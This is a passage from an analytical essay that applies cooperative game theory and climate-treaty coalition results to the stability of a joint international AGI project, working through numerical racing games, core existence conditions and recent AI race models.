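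If A and B left together, each would cut its racing from 4 to 2. Between them they would lose 12 by racing less but avoid 16 in harm to themselves, so they would be 4 better off than without any agreement.

A and B could carry out the same plan inside the three-state agreement, with L not slowing down at all. L would then pay a fifth of the cost, because it also benefits from their restraint. A and B would pay 9.6 instead of 12, so their gain would rise from 4 to 6.4. L would also be better off, since it would pay 2.4 and avoid 4 in harm.

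A and B do better still under the efficient agreement. Each state gets a fixed percentage of the total gain, so the plan with the highest total gain is also best for A and B. That plan gives the two states 13.6 in total, more than three times what they would gain by leaving.

This argument works for any coalition. Whatever a coalition could do after leaving, it could also do inside the agreement, where the other states would pay part of the cost, and all the states together can usually find a better plan. If harm is proportional to emissions, the states outside the coalition would behave exactly as they would without an agreement, so a departing coalition can't gain from their response.

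### What the leader gets

If racing harms the leader at all, the rule guarantees it more than it could get alone, but not necessarily much more. L gets 175.9 instead of 172.5, a gain of about 2%.

A leader that fears the race less gets a smaller share. The table below varies only the harm that each unit of racing does to L.

| Marginal harm to L | Total gain from the agreement | Net payment to L | L's gain under the transfers | Most that L could gain in the gamma-core |
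|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 14.25 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 10.25 |
| 1 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 13 |
| 2 | 24 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

A leader that suffers no harm receives the largest payment, 8, but gains nothing because the payment only covers its cost of restraint. This agreement is still in the gamma-core, which requires only that L can't do better by leaving, but L would have no reason to sign.

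The last column shows that L's small share comes from the transfer rule, and that other stable divisions would give it much more. When its marginal harm is 1, L could take as much as 13 of the total gain of 17. A and B could gain the remaining 4 by leaving together, so they have no reason to leave as long as they get at least that much. The Chander–Tulkens transfers therefore show that a stable division exists, but if joining had drawbacks worth more than 3.4 to L that the model leaves out, the states would need to choose a different division.

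The leader's productive strength has no effect on its gain. With a strength of 100 instead of 20, L would race at 99 without an agreement and 95 with one. It would still slow down by 4 units, at a cost of 12. The refund, the charges, the total gain of 17 and every coalition's gain from leaving would also stay the same.

L's payoff would be much higher, at 4,892.5 without the agreement and 4,895.9 with it. Each follower would be much worse off because of L's extra racing, at −198 without the agreement and −191.2 with it. Yet no state or pair would have any more reason to leave. Knowing that L could get 99.9% of its agreement payoff alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the gamma-core is empty.

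This resembles the earlier case in which a technical advance helped the leader equally inside and outside the joint project. Here, however, the leader's strength also hurts the followers, by the same amount with or without the agreement.

More generally, the leader's gain function can affect the size of its cost of restraint, so a different function could change the transfers and the total gain. With proportional harm, though, it can't empty the gamma-core as long as the basic conditions hold, such as each extra unit of emissions bringing a smaller gain than the last. (The example also needs every state to race at least a little in the efficient outcome. The followers do, but only just.)

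### When harm gets steeper

The harm from an extra unit of emissions often depends on how much there already is. For example, a tonne of carbon probably does more damage in a hot world than in a cool one. The marginal harm π_i is then not constant, and the transfer rule uses its value at the efficient outcome.

Outsiders' emissions now also depend on what the coalition does. When a coalition cuts its emissions, total emissions fall, so the next unit does less harm and each outsider has less reason to hold back. Outsiders therefore tend to emit more, which offsets part of the coalition's cut. The short argument above doesn't cover this because it depends on outsiders' choices staying the same.

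Chander and Tulkens proved in a second theorem for this case that the transfers still give a division in the gamma-core if all countries have the same production function. The countries can differ in how much they suffer from emissions, but they must all gain the same amount from the same level of emitting. This theorem helps little with an AGI race that has a clear leader, because much of L's lead comes from getting more out of the same amount of racing.

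Carsten Helm's *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game* (2001) removed this restriction by proving that the gamma-core is non-empty under standard convexity assumptions alone (roughly, that as emissions rise, the gains level off and the harms grow faster). Helm used the Bondareva–Shapley test, showing that no timetable for dividing states' time among coalitions yields more than all the states working together.

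Helm's result is more general but less practical, because it proves that a stable division exists without showing that the Chander–Tulkens transfers lead to one. A negotiator would have to find the division some other way.

### Stamatopoulos's averaging proof

Stamatopoulos extended Helm's method beyond pollution to a broad class of games between unequal players, in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and the total of everyone's actions. Many economic models have this form, including markets with a few large firms, contests, and the supply of public goods.

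He makes two main assumptions. A higher total must either be bad for all players or good for all of them. And the benefit to a player of doing a little more must fall both as it does more itself and as the total rises. (Proportional harm is a borderline case, because the total has no effect on that benefit, but Chander and Tulkens's own theorem covers it.)

The proof turns any timetable into a single plan for the whole set of players. In this plan, each player's action is the average of its actions in the coalitions it belongs to, weighted by the time it spends in each.

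In the racing example, suppose each of the three pairs operates half the time. L races at 17 with either follower, so it averages 17. A races at 3 with L and at 2 with B, so it averages 2.5, and B's average is the same. Total racing under the averaged plan is 22.

This is less than the total that any state faces in the timetable. When L works with A, the total is 24 because B is outside the pair and racing at 4, and the same happens when L works with B. But B's average of 2.5 counts only the time it spends inside a coalition, when it restrains itself. The averaged plan in effect replaces the outsiders' full-speed racing with the slower racing they do as members.

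Stamatopoulos proves that this always happens when a higher total is bad for everyone. When a coalition forms, its members never do more in total than they would without an agreement, and outsiders never do less. The total under the averaged plan is therefore never higher than the average total that each player faces in its own coalitions.

Averaging the actions doesn't hurt anyone either. Because gains flatten out, racing at 2.5 all the time brings A at least as much as racing at 3 half the time and at 2 the other half. The averaged plan therefore produces at least as much as the timetable, and so does the whole set's best plan, since the set could choose the averaged one.

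With the numbers above, the timetable produces (137 + 137 − 72)/2 = 101, the averaged plan 109.25, and the efficient plan 113.5. The same comparison works for every other timetable, so the core is non-empty by the Bondareva–Shapley test. When a higher total is good for everyone, as with contributions to a public good, the proof is the same with the inequalities on actions reversed.

This proof seems to have a gap as presented in the 2018 working paper. The averaging step needs a player's payoff to be concave in the player's own action and the total taken together, so that the payoff from an average of two combinations is never below the average of their payoffs. Stamatopoulos says this follows from his second assumption, but the assumption doesn't guarantee it. For example, if the price in a market falls steadily as total output rises, a firm's revenue satisfies both assumptions but isn't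 concave in this sense.

The result may well still hold for such a market, but that step would need a different argument. The pollution model avoids this problem because each country's payoff separates into a gain from its own emissions and a harm from the total. If one state's racing changed how much another state *gained* from its own racing, the payoff would no longer separate this way, and the step would need to be checked again.

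### A division based on permits

Helm's proof doesn't supply a specific stable division for cases where each added unit of emissions does more harm than the last, so researchers have recently looked for one. In *The w-value*, Fan and Wang (2025) propose a division that combines taxes and subsidies with a market in pollution permits. They treat cutting emissions to the efficient level and sharing the gains as two separate problems.

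Emissions fall because each country faces a net price for every unit it emits, equal to the harm that unit does to all the other countries. In the racing example, L would pay 4 per unit and each follower would pay 3. L would then race at 15 and the followers at 1, which are the efficient levels. The initial allocation of permits determines how much each country gains, since a country with more permits than it needs can sell the rest.

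Fan and Wang claim that their way of allocating permits always leads to a division in the gamma-core, even when countries have different production functions. In their definition of the gamma-core, a departing coalition chooses its emissions first, knowing how the outsiders will respond, whereas in Stamatopoulos's definition everyone chooses at once. Moving first can't hurt the coalition, so their version of the core is at least as hard to satisfy.

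### Testing the transfers on a climate model

Johan Eyckmans and Tulkens tested the idea on a numerical model of the world economy and climate in *Simulating Coalitionally Stable Burden Sharing Agreements for the Climate Change Problem*, first published in 2003 and republished as Eyckmans and Tulkens (2006). They found that, with transfers based on the Chander–Tulkens rule, the efficient climate policy was in the gamma-core.

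In *Climate coalitions*, Bréchet, Gerard and Tulkens (2007) repeated the exercise with newer data and described both sets of results. The model divides the world into six players: the US, Japan, Europe, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. Between 2000 and 2300, each chooses how much to invest and how much to cut emissions. Damage rises more and more steeply with temperature, and the players have different economies, so neither of Chander and Tulkens's theorems applies directly.

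The researchers therefore calculated the worth of all 63 possible coalitions. Without transfers, 14 of them in the original version and 18 in the update could have done better by leaving the efficient agreement. With transfers, none could have in either version.

The transfers in these simulations give each region its payoff without an agreement plus a share of the total gain proportional to its marginal harm over the whole period. The payments are the same as under the refund rule if harm is proportional to emissions, but they can differ if harm rises faster than emissions. The simulations therefore test a close variant of the original transfers.

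The agreement with transfers was still in the gamma-core when Bréchet and colleagues tried different assumptions. In one test, they halved the speed at which China's economy becomes less carbon-intensive, which raised Chinese emissions in 2100 by 60% if climate policy didn't change. In another, they increased by 50% the exponent that governs how quickly damage rises with temperature, which tripled the gain from cooperation.

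These results are encouraging because they go beyond the cases that Chander and Tulkens's theorems cover. But six players is very few for a global treaty. One player, the rest of the world, contains most of the world's countries, so the calculations can't show whether some of those countries would want to leave, either as their own group or with China or the US. The simulations also use the gamma assumption throughout, so they don't test whether the remaining regions would stop cooperating after a departure.

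Actual climate treaties aren't much of a test of these transfers either. Grabisch and colleagues point out that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the US left the Paris Agreement. But neither treaty had payments that refunded each country's cost of cutting emissions and divided the bill according to harm, so we can't tell from these departures whether such payments would have kept either country in.

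## Which assumptions of the climate result fail for a joint AGI project?

The Chander–Tulkens theorem covers countries that cooperate only on cutting emissions. A joint AGI project would give its members both restraint and capability, and a state's departure would affect the two very differently.

Restraint means a slower and safer race. If less racing makes a catastrophe less likely, every state is safer, including any that have left the project. Nobody can withhold this benefit, just as nobody can withhold a cooler climate from a country that leaves a climate treaty. Capability means the AGI itself and the power that comes with it. Members can keep it from outsiders and also use it against those outsiders, for example by taking over their export markets or threatening to attack.

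The theorem assumes that harm depends only on total emissions, that each extra unit of emissions brings a smaller gain than the last, and that payments can move payoff freely between countries. An agreement to restrain AGI development fits these assumptions fairly well, but a joint project to build AGI can violate all three.

### Restraint

If every AI programme carries its own chance of an accident, the dangers add up across states, roughly as emissions do. But the danger might depend only on whoever is furthest ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers who risk disaster when the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research. In this model, how close behind the other developer is does not affect the risk.

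Suppose we change the earlier racing example so that harm depends on the fastest state instead of the total. (All the numerical games in this section are made up.) Without an agreement, L still races at 19, but each follower speeds up from 4 to 6 because its own racing no longer adds to the harm. Only L needs to slow down. If it drops to 15, it gives up 12 in gains and the three states together avoid 20 in harm, so the agreement is worth 8. L and one follower could gain 2 by themselves. A and B could gain nothing without L, because L would race at 19 whatever they did.

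L is therefore indispensable to any gain from restraint, and the earlier proof for an indispensable leader shows that the core isn't empty. The Chander–Tulkens transfers still work. L gets its 12 back and pays a fifth of the total cost, which leaves it 1.6 better off than without an agreement, while each follower gains 3.2. So the result holds here even though the assumption about totals fails, at least when the leader stays ahead after slowing down. Stamatopoulos leaves the general case, where payoffs don't depend on the sum of everyone's actions, to future research.

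The assumption of diminishing returns is more of a problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each step forward raises a developer's profit by the same percentage, so the gains from racing grow instead of levelling off. For some levels of risk, the model also has two stable outcomes without any agreement, one where both developers race and one where both hold back. Stamatopoulos's assumptions rule this out because they guarantee exactly one equilibrium whichever coalition forms. With two equilibria, a state's payoff from leaving has no single value, even under the gamma assumption.

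Payments seem easier. A state that slows down mostly loses revenue and growth, and other states can make up for that with money, if they can be trusted to pay.

### A prize that only one project can win

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the first project with at least 60 of the world's 100 units of computing power, and everyone else gets nothing. States can pool their units.

If L has 40 units and A and B have 30 each, any two of them can win but none can win alone. This is the majority game again, so the core is empty. L's extra 10 units don't help it, because A and B can win without it. If L has 60 units and the followers have 20 each, L can win alone. The core then contains exactly one division, which gives L all 100 and the followers nothing.

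| Units held by L, A and B | Units needed to win | Who can win | Stable divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 30 | 60 | any two states | none |
| 50, 25, 25 | 60 | L with either follower | L gets all 100 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 60 | L alone | L gets all 100 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 75 | only all three together | any split of the 100 |

The change happens long before L can win alone. If L has 41 units and each follower has 29.5, A and B have only 59 together, which is too few to win without L, while L needs only one of them. Because the followers have lost their joint fall-back, the only stable division gives L everything, like the monopolist in the bargaining experiments, even though L would still get nothing alone.

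The US has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. If computing power alone decided the race, it would be in the position of the leader with 60 units, unless winning took more than that 75%.

The climate proof fails here at its averaging step. If each of the three pairs works half the time, each wins half of the prize of 100, for a total of 150. Averaging their efforts gives one project with all the world's computing power, but that project wins only 100.

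A single prize doesn't always empty the core, though. Suppose that each project's chance of winning equals its share of computing power. With 40, 30 and 30 units, states gain nothing by pooling, and the only stable division is 40, 30 and 30. Now suppose that the chances are proportional to the *square* of each project's computing power. L and either follower would have an 84% chance against the other follower, and A and B would have a 69% chance against L. The three pairs could then expect about 238 in total, more than the 200 that any division of the prize would give them, so the core is empty. Increasing returns to pooling cause this, and a sharp threshold is the most extreme case of them.

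It is hard to say how sharp the real threshold would be. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, its sharpness depends on how uncertain the technology is. The slightest advantage guarantees victory when there is almost no uncertainty, and the laggard's chances improve as uncertainty grows.

Being first might also matter less for AGI than for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly everything. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if capability jumped very rapidly, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and if the system undermined nuclear deterrence. With AGI, a state might benefit more from spreading the technology through its economy than from inventing it. The game with one prize would then describe the situation poorly, and the followers would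 have more to share.

### Harm aimed at outsiders

One state's capability can hurt others without violating the assumption about totals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, each developer's profit falls as its rival advances. The rival's capability equals the total minus the developer's own, so this harm can still be written in terms of the total.

The climate result no longer guarantees a division that satisfies every group of states when the harm depends on who belongs to which coalition. Countries in a climate treaty still harm each other with their remaining emissions. But members of a joint AGI project would presumably not use the AGI against each other, so a state's safety would depend on whether it was a member.

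*On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969) illustrates the effect of this kind of harm with a game about garbage. Each of three players has one bag of garbage and has to dump it in somebody's yard, where it reduces the owner's payoff by 1. If two players team up, they can dump both their bags on the third, who can dump only one bag on them, so the pair loses 1. If all three cooperate, there is no outsider to dump on, so they lose 3 in total.

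Under an equal division, each player would lose 1, so any pair would lose 2 when it could lose only 1 by leaving. No other division works either, for the same reason as in the majority game. The losses of the three pairs always add up to 6, so at least one pair must lose 2 or more, and the core is empty. The gamma assumption doesn't affect this, because a departing pair leaves only one player, who has nobody to team up with or split from.

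In the climate model, two countries that leave a treaty suffer from any extra pollution they emit, because they can't send all of it to the third country. This made it possible for the agreement to satisfy every coalition.

States with AGI wouldn't be forced to hurt anyone, whereas garbage has to go somewhere, but the garbage game is equivalent to one where each state can take 1 from an outsider, since one player gains 1 by dumping a bag and another loses 1. Two states could then take 2 from the third and lose 1 to it, leaving the pair 1 better off in total. All three together would gain nothing because they would have nobody to take from, so some pair would always want to leave.

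The core is no longer empty if attacks are so wasteful that an attacker keeps only half of what its victim loses. Two states that leave then gain 1 by attacking the third and lose 1 to its attack, so leaving gets them nothing. A joint project is therefore more vulnerable to members who could capture an outsider's markets or technology than to members who could only destroy things. The core is also not empty if full cooperation brings other benefits worth at least 1.5, such as greater safety for everyone.

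### Paying for security

The remaining assumption, that money can make up for any loss, is doubtful when a state stands to lose its security. Katzke and Futerman assume that states value survival above all and consider being completely at a rival's mercy as bad as human extinction. If so, no payment would persuade a follower to let the leader control AGI alone, or a leader to give up control to a rival.

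States might instead want a say in how the AGI is used, which can't be divided like money. Giving a follower a veto might hurt the leader far more than it helps the follower, or far less. A coalition's worth would then no longer be a single number that its members can split however they like, so neither the Chander–Tulkens transfers nor the form of the Bondareva–Shapley test used so far would apply.

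This is less of an obstacle if followers mainly want cheap access to AGI and a share of the economic growth it brings, because money can substitute for both.

### How models of the race value going alone

Recent models of the AI race give very different values for going alone, partly because their assumptions about the danger differ. All have only two players, and none includes a joint project that shares capability.

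In Katzke and Futerman's game, the players are states, mainly the US and China, which choose whether to develop superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The printed table swaps the last two payoffs, but their argument only works in this order.) Each state wants to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

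With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. If one state left an agreement, the other would race as well, and the leaver would get only 1. So the two could divide their total of 20 in any way that gave each at least 1.

The numbers are illustrative and depend mostly on the assumption that racing alone is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it could provoke a war. They also argue that racing would make losing control more likely and more disastrous, and that even success could concentrate enough power in a few hands to end democracy in the winning country. Someone who expects less danger would put the payoff for racing alone much higher than 2, and if it were above 10, the trust dilemma would disappear.

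In Roussel and colleagues' model, the value of racing varies because a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth anything from 0 to 1, depending on how much the winner's advantage matters. If a state loses control of its AI, both states suffer harm, C, which can be larger than the value of winning. A pause delays the technology but doesn't prevent it, so one state still wins eventually.

They find four possible situations: both states want to pause whatever the other does, both end up racing, they face a trust dilemma, or the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. The last is the most relevant to a project with a clear leader, and their formulas can show what payments would do. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that a catastrophe harms each state twice as much as a safe win would benefit it,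 and that technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1 in their notation).

Suppose a safe win is worth 100. Without an agreement, the leader would pause and expect about 57, while the follower would race and expect about 18. If both paused, the leader would expect 90 and the follower 10, so the total would rise from about 75 to 100. The follower would agree to pause only if the leader transferred at least 8 to it, which is much less than the roughly 33 the leader would gain. Any agreement that left the leader with between 57 and 82 would be stable. Here the *leader* compensates the follower, because the leader has more to lose if the follower races.

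This assumes the race is a single decision by two states. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states would make a pause harder to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms, although they think the results might also apply to the US and China. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, on a scale where 1 is a firm's top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

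A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. If both firms slow down to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because it also avoids some of the damage from its rival's progress. If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

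- if the danger is below the first amount, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown;
- if it is between the two, racing and holding back are both equilibria;
- if it is above the second amount, holding back is an equilibrium and racing no matter what isn't.

A leader that holds back loses its lead, because the follower keeps racing until it has caught up. In one example in the middle range, slowing down against a rival that will race anyway gets the leader only about 1.5% less than racing, but that is enough to make it race. It would slow down if it expected the rival to hold back after catching up. So the model doesn't give a single payoff for a leader without an agreement. If safety research is far enough behind, the leader prefers racing forever to waiting for it.

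In the model, the only harm from a disaster is lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### The case for keeping a lead

Some people think a lead is valuable enough to justify racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence would let its owners dominate everyone else militarily. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that a pause by the US alone would give China an enormous advantage. The Institute noted that Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment, shortly after a public call to ban it.

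Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state could rationally build superintelligence despite the risk to humanity. Suppose the US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, an outcome the US considers just as bad as losing control. A US government that put national survival first would then go ahead. The trust dilemma does not remove this problem, since it gives states a reason to hold back only if they trust each other enough.

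A lead could also make it easier to be careful. Under the same assumptions about uncertainty and the loser's payoff as above, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that a state with a 90% chance of winning will pause even if its rival keeps racing, provided a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe win is good. If the two states were level, the catastrophe would have to be almost nine times as bad for a state to pause.

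Katzke and Futerman reply that a leader might not be able to keep its lead. Rivals can keep up if they can steal its research, and if they can't, they may attack its data centres before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman think a US project would be too large to hide, so China would probably know when the project was close to success.

Opinions have also moved since 2024. Katzke and Futerman quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a supporter of using AI to give democracies military superiority. Fudenberg and Koh cite Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

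### When the project provides both

Restraint can make a project stable when capability alone wouldn't. Suppose again that AGI is worth 100 and takes 60 units of computing power. All three states together could build it slowly and safely. A smaller group would have to hurry in case the outsiders caught up or tried to stop it, which would bring the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume. A catastrophe would destroy the value of AGI, and every state would lose a further K.

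With 40, 30 and 30 units, each pair could now expect 85 from the prize, minus 0.3K for the two states' share of the danger. If K is zero, the core is still empty, because the three pairs are worth 255 in total. Once K is about 61 or more, that total falls to 200 or less and a stable division exists, even though each state's loss from a catastrophe can still be smaller than the value of the prize.

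With 60, 20 and 20 units, the leader, L, no longer has to get everything. If K is 100, L can expect 70 by going alone (85 from the prize minus 15 for the danger), so the followers can get up to 30 between them. They might get much less, or even end up paying L, because each would lose 15 if L went ahead without them.

The followers' share depends on how large the leader thinks the risk is. If L put the risk at 5% instead of 15%, it would expect 90 from going alone, leaving at most 10 for A and B.

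## What would the other states do if the leader left?

In the last example, L expected 90 from going alone, but that figure depends partly on what A and B would do after L left. They might run two small programmes or pool everything in one rival project, and L's payoff would differ between the two cases. L therefore can't put a value on going alone without predicting how the remaining states would regroup.

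A complete description would list what each coalition gets under every possible grouping of the other states. Game theorists call this a partition function. The list gets long quickly, since three followers can group themselves in five ways and ten can do so in 115,975. Most analysts therefore pick one prediction of how the others will group themselves and use it to calculate the core.

### Worst case, break-up or united front

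Game theorists call the worst-case prediction the alpha assumption, and it goes back to Robert Aumann in 1959. The main alternatives are the gamma assumption, under which the remaining states split up, and the delta assumption, under which they stay together.

In the earlier racing game with L, A and B, L gets at most 156.5 by leaving under alpha and 172.5 under gamma. It gets 176.5 under delta, because A and B would race at only 2 each and L would benefit without slowing down.

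Whether delta or gamma is more favourable to the state that leaves depends on how it is affected when outsiders merge. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, distinguish positive externalities, where such a merger helps the departing coalition, from negative ones, where it hurts. When externalities are positive, gamma predicts the worst grouping of outsiders for the departing coalition and delta predicts the best. When they are negative, the reverse is true. Restraint is a positive externality and a rival AGI programme is usually a negative one, so a leader that assumes gamma is pessimistic about the restraint it could enjoy from outside and optimistic about the competition it would face.

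The names can mislead, because *A friendly computable characteristic function* (Reddy and Zaccour, 2014), a paper from the Montreal research centre GERAD, uses "delta" for something else. In that paper, the outsiders keep doing what they would do without any agreement, rather than uniting or responding to the departure. This assumption is meant to reduce computation. A climate model with 16 regions has 65,535 possible coalitions, and under gamma nearly all of them require solving for an equilibrium between the coalition and each outsider. Holding the outsiders' actions fixed reduces each of those problems to the simpler one of finding the coalition's best plan.

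Reddy and Zaccour prove that, in the Chander–Tulkens pollution model, what they call the delta-core is never empty and lies inside the gamma-core. In the racing game the two cores are the same, because harm is proportional and outsiders race at the same speed regardless. If delta is defined in the usual way, the core of the same kind of game can be empty.

### When the others keep restraining themselves

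The racing model shows when this happens. Let there be n states, and let Π be the sum of their marginal harms π_i. Without an agreement, state i counts only its own harm. Under the efficient agreement it counts everyone's, so it slows down by Π − π_i. These cuts add up to (n − 1)Π, which avoids (n − 1)Π² of harm. Slowing down costs state i (Π² − π_i²)/2. Subtracting all the costs from the avoided harm gives the total gain from the agreement:

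(n/2 − 1)Π² + Σπ_i²/2.

Now suppose that state i leaves and the others stay together. They no longer count the harm to i, but they still count the harm to one another, so together they cut their racing by (n − 2)(Π − π_i). State i doesn't slow down at all. Compared with no agreement, it gains

π_i(n − 2)(Π − π_i),

and it will demand at least that much to stay.

Take a leader with a marginal harm of 1 and three followers with 2 each. (These numbers, like those in the other games below, are made up. The states' productive strengths don't matter as long as every state still races a little under the agreement.)

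| Gain compared with no agreement | L | Each follower | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, and the others split up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves, and the others stay together | 12 | 20 | 72 |
| Stays, with the Chander–Tulkens transfers | 7.9 | 15.9 | 55.5 |

Under delta, the four states together demand 72, but the agreement produces only 55.5, so the core is empty. Under gamma, the transfers work as before. The technology and the dangers are the same in both cases, which differ only in the prediction about what the remaining states would do.

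The three-state version narrowly avoids this problem. L demands 4 and each of the two followers demands 6, for a total of 16 out of a gain of 17. The Chander–Tulkens transfers would fail under delta because they give L only 3.4, but other divisions would satisfy everyone.

More generally, the individual demands fit within the total gain only if Σπ_i²/Π² is at least (n − 2)/(2n − 3). The left side measures how concentrated the harm is, and ranges from 1/n if all states suffer equally to 1 if a single state suffers all of it. Three states always meet this condition. Four states need a value of at least 0.4, and here it is 0.27. They would meet it if the harms were 1, 1, 1 and 6, because the state that suffers most would gain little from the restraint of three others who hardly fear the race. Doubling every state's harm makes no difference, since it multiplies both the gain and the demands by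 four. An AI catastrophe would probably hurt many states badly, which is closer to the case where the demands exceed the gain.

The followers can free-ride even when the leader cannot. In the variant where the danger depends only on whoever is furthest ahead, L gains nothing from the followers' restraint, so it has nothing to free-ride on. But if A left, L would still slow down somewhat for B's sake, and A would gain 4 from that. B could likewise gain 4 by leaving. The whole agreement is worth 8, so under delta the only stable division gives 4 to each follower and nothing to L, which does all the slowing down.

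### When the others can build a rival

For capability the two assumptions trade places. Suppose that the joint project is worth 100 and that the states could otherwise get the following:

| Grouping | L's side | The rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, A and B all separate | 90 | 2 each | 94 |
| L alone, A and B united | 75 | 15 together | 90 |
| L with one follower | 92 together | 1 | 93 |

No way of splitting up produces more than 94, so the joint project is the best plan for the three states as a whole.

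Under gamma the core is still empty. L demands 90 because it expects A and B to split up, and A and B demand the 15 they can get by leaving together. These claims add up to 105, which is more than there is to divide. But they can't both come true, because L gets 90 only if A and B are apart, and A and B get 15 only if they are together. The excess therefore means only that the claims rest on incompatible predictions, whereas in a game without externalities it would mean that the states did better apart.

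Under delta, L expects a united rival and demands only 75. Each follower adds 8 to the joint project, so neither can get more than that, and together they need at least 15. L therefore gets between 84 and 85 and each follower between 7 and 8, and the split of 85, 7.5 and 7.5 is stable. A credible rival project makes agreement possible by lowering what the leader can expect if it leaves. In the restraint game, a credible promise by the others to stay together has the opposite effect, because it makes leaving more attractive.

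The margin is thin, though. The core would be empty under delta too if the rival project were worth 17 instead of 15, because the three pairs could then make 92 + 92 + 17 = 201, just over twice the worth of the joint project. The joint project is most stable when the followers' rival project would take a lot away from the leader without being worth very much to the followers.

### Not knowing how they would regroup

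A leader deciding whether to leave probably wouldn't be certain how the other states would respond. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each coalition assign a probability to every possible grouping of the outsiders and calculate its own worth as an average weighted by those probabilities. Gamma is the special case where a coalition is sure the others will split up, and delta is the case where it is sure they will unite.

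In the capability game, let q be the probability L gives to A and B uniting if it leaves. L's expected payoff from leaving is then 90 − 15q. The project has 85 left for L after giving the followers their 15, so a stable division exists if q is at least one third. In the four-state restraint game, let each state think that if it leaves, the other three will all stay together with probability q and otherwise all split up. The states' demands then total 72q, which fits within 55.5 if q is no more than about 77%. So the core is non-empty in both games when q is between one third and about 77%, but it is empty in one of them if states are certain that the others would unite or certain that they would split up.

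| What a departing coalition expects | Four-state restraint game | Three-state capability game |
|---|---|---|
| The worst (alpha) | core exists | core exists |
| The others split up (gamma) | core exists | empty |
| The others stay together (delta) | empty | core exists |
| Every grouping equally likely | core exists | core exists |

(For capability, the alpha entry considers only the outcomes listed earlier. The worst of these for L is a united rival, which is what delta predicts anyway.)

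Assuming equal odds doesn't always leave a division that every group would accept. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Cooperative oligopoly games*, applied equal odds to a market of identical firms that choose how much to produce, where a firm outside the cartel benefits if its rivals merge and cut output. They found that the core is empty with three to ten firms and non-empty with eleven or more. If the cartel's full profit is 100, one of three firms expects 34.6 from leaving, which is more than its equal share of 33.3. One of eleven firms expects 9.0, which is less than its equal share of 9.1. The gamma-core of the same market is non-empty for any number of firms.

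Their 2026 paper looks for beliefs that guarantee a core in general. When externalities are positive, coalitions must think large groupings of outsiders less likely as the number of players grows, on the grounds that bigger groups find it harder to coordinate. With three players, a player that leaves alone must also think the other two are fairly unlikely to unite. When externalities are negative, the condition on large groupings is reversed.

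These conditions are less informative than they sound. In the proof, every player gets an equal share, which shrinks as players join unless the total grows. The only beliefs allowed are those under which the payoff from leaving shrinks at least as fast, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The players are also identical, so none of them is a leader.

The beliefs can also be wrong. If A and B would certainly unite but L thinks the chance is only one in ten, L expects 88.5 from leaving and turns down any division that A and B would accept. The prospect of a rival project therefore helps stability only if the leader believes the project would form.

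### Small coalitions or one big one?

Climate economists have argued since the 1990s over which of these predictions is right. Tulkens named the two camps in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*. Scott Barrett, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco defended the "small stable coalitions" thesis, that only a few of the countries concerned will ever sign a treaty together. Chander and Tulkens defended the "grand stable coalition" of all the countries.

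Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco borrowed their stability test from cartel theory. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving alone while the rest stay together, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. The internal test applies the delta assumption to one departing state at a time.

With ten identical states in the racing model, each with a marginal harm of 1, the largest stable coalition has three members. Each member gains 2 and would gain the same by leaving. Each of the seven outsiders gains 6 and would gain only 4.5 by joining as the fourth member. Together the ten states gain 48, about 12% of the 405 they would gain if they all cooperated. Adding more states doesn't make the stable coalition any larger.

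Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, object that this test assumes the remaining countries will tolerate a free rider and even adjust to it. They think this is rational only if the free rider is unimportant. If it has a lot of emissions to cut, or would pay a large share of the cost, the others lose so much when it leaves that they do better to threaten to break up the coalition, which is the threat the gamma-core relies on to deter free riding.

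Barrett's reply was that nobody would believe such a threat. The three-state racing game shows what divides them:

| | L | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement, with transfers | 175.9 | −31.2 |
| L leaves, A and B stay together | 176.5 | −36 |
| L leaves, A and B split up | 172.5 | −38 |

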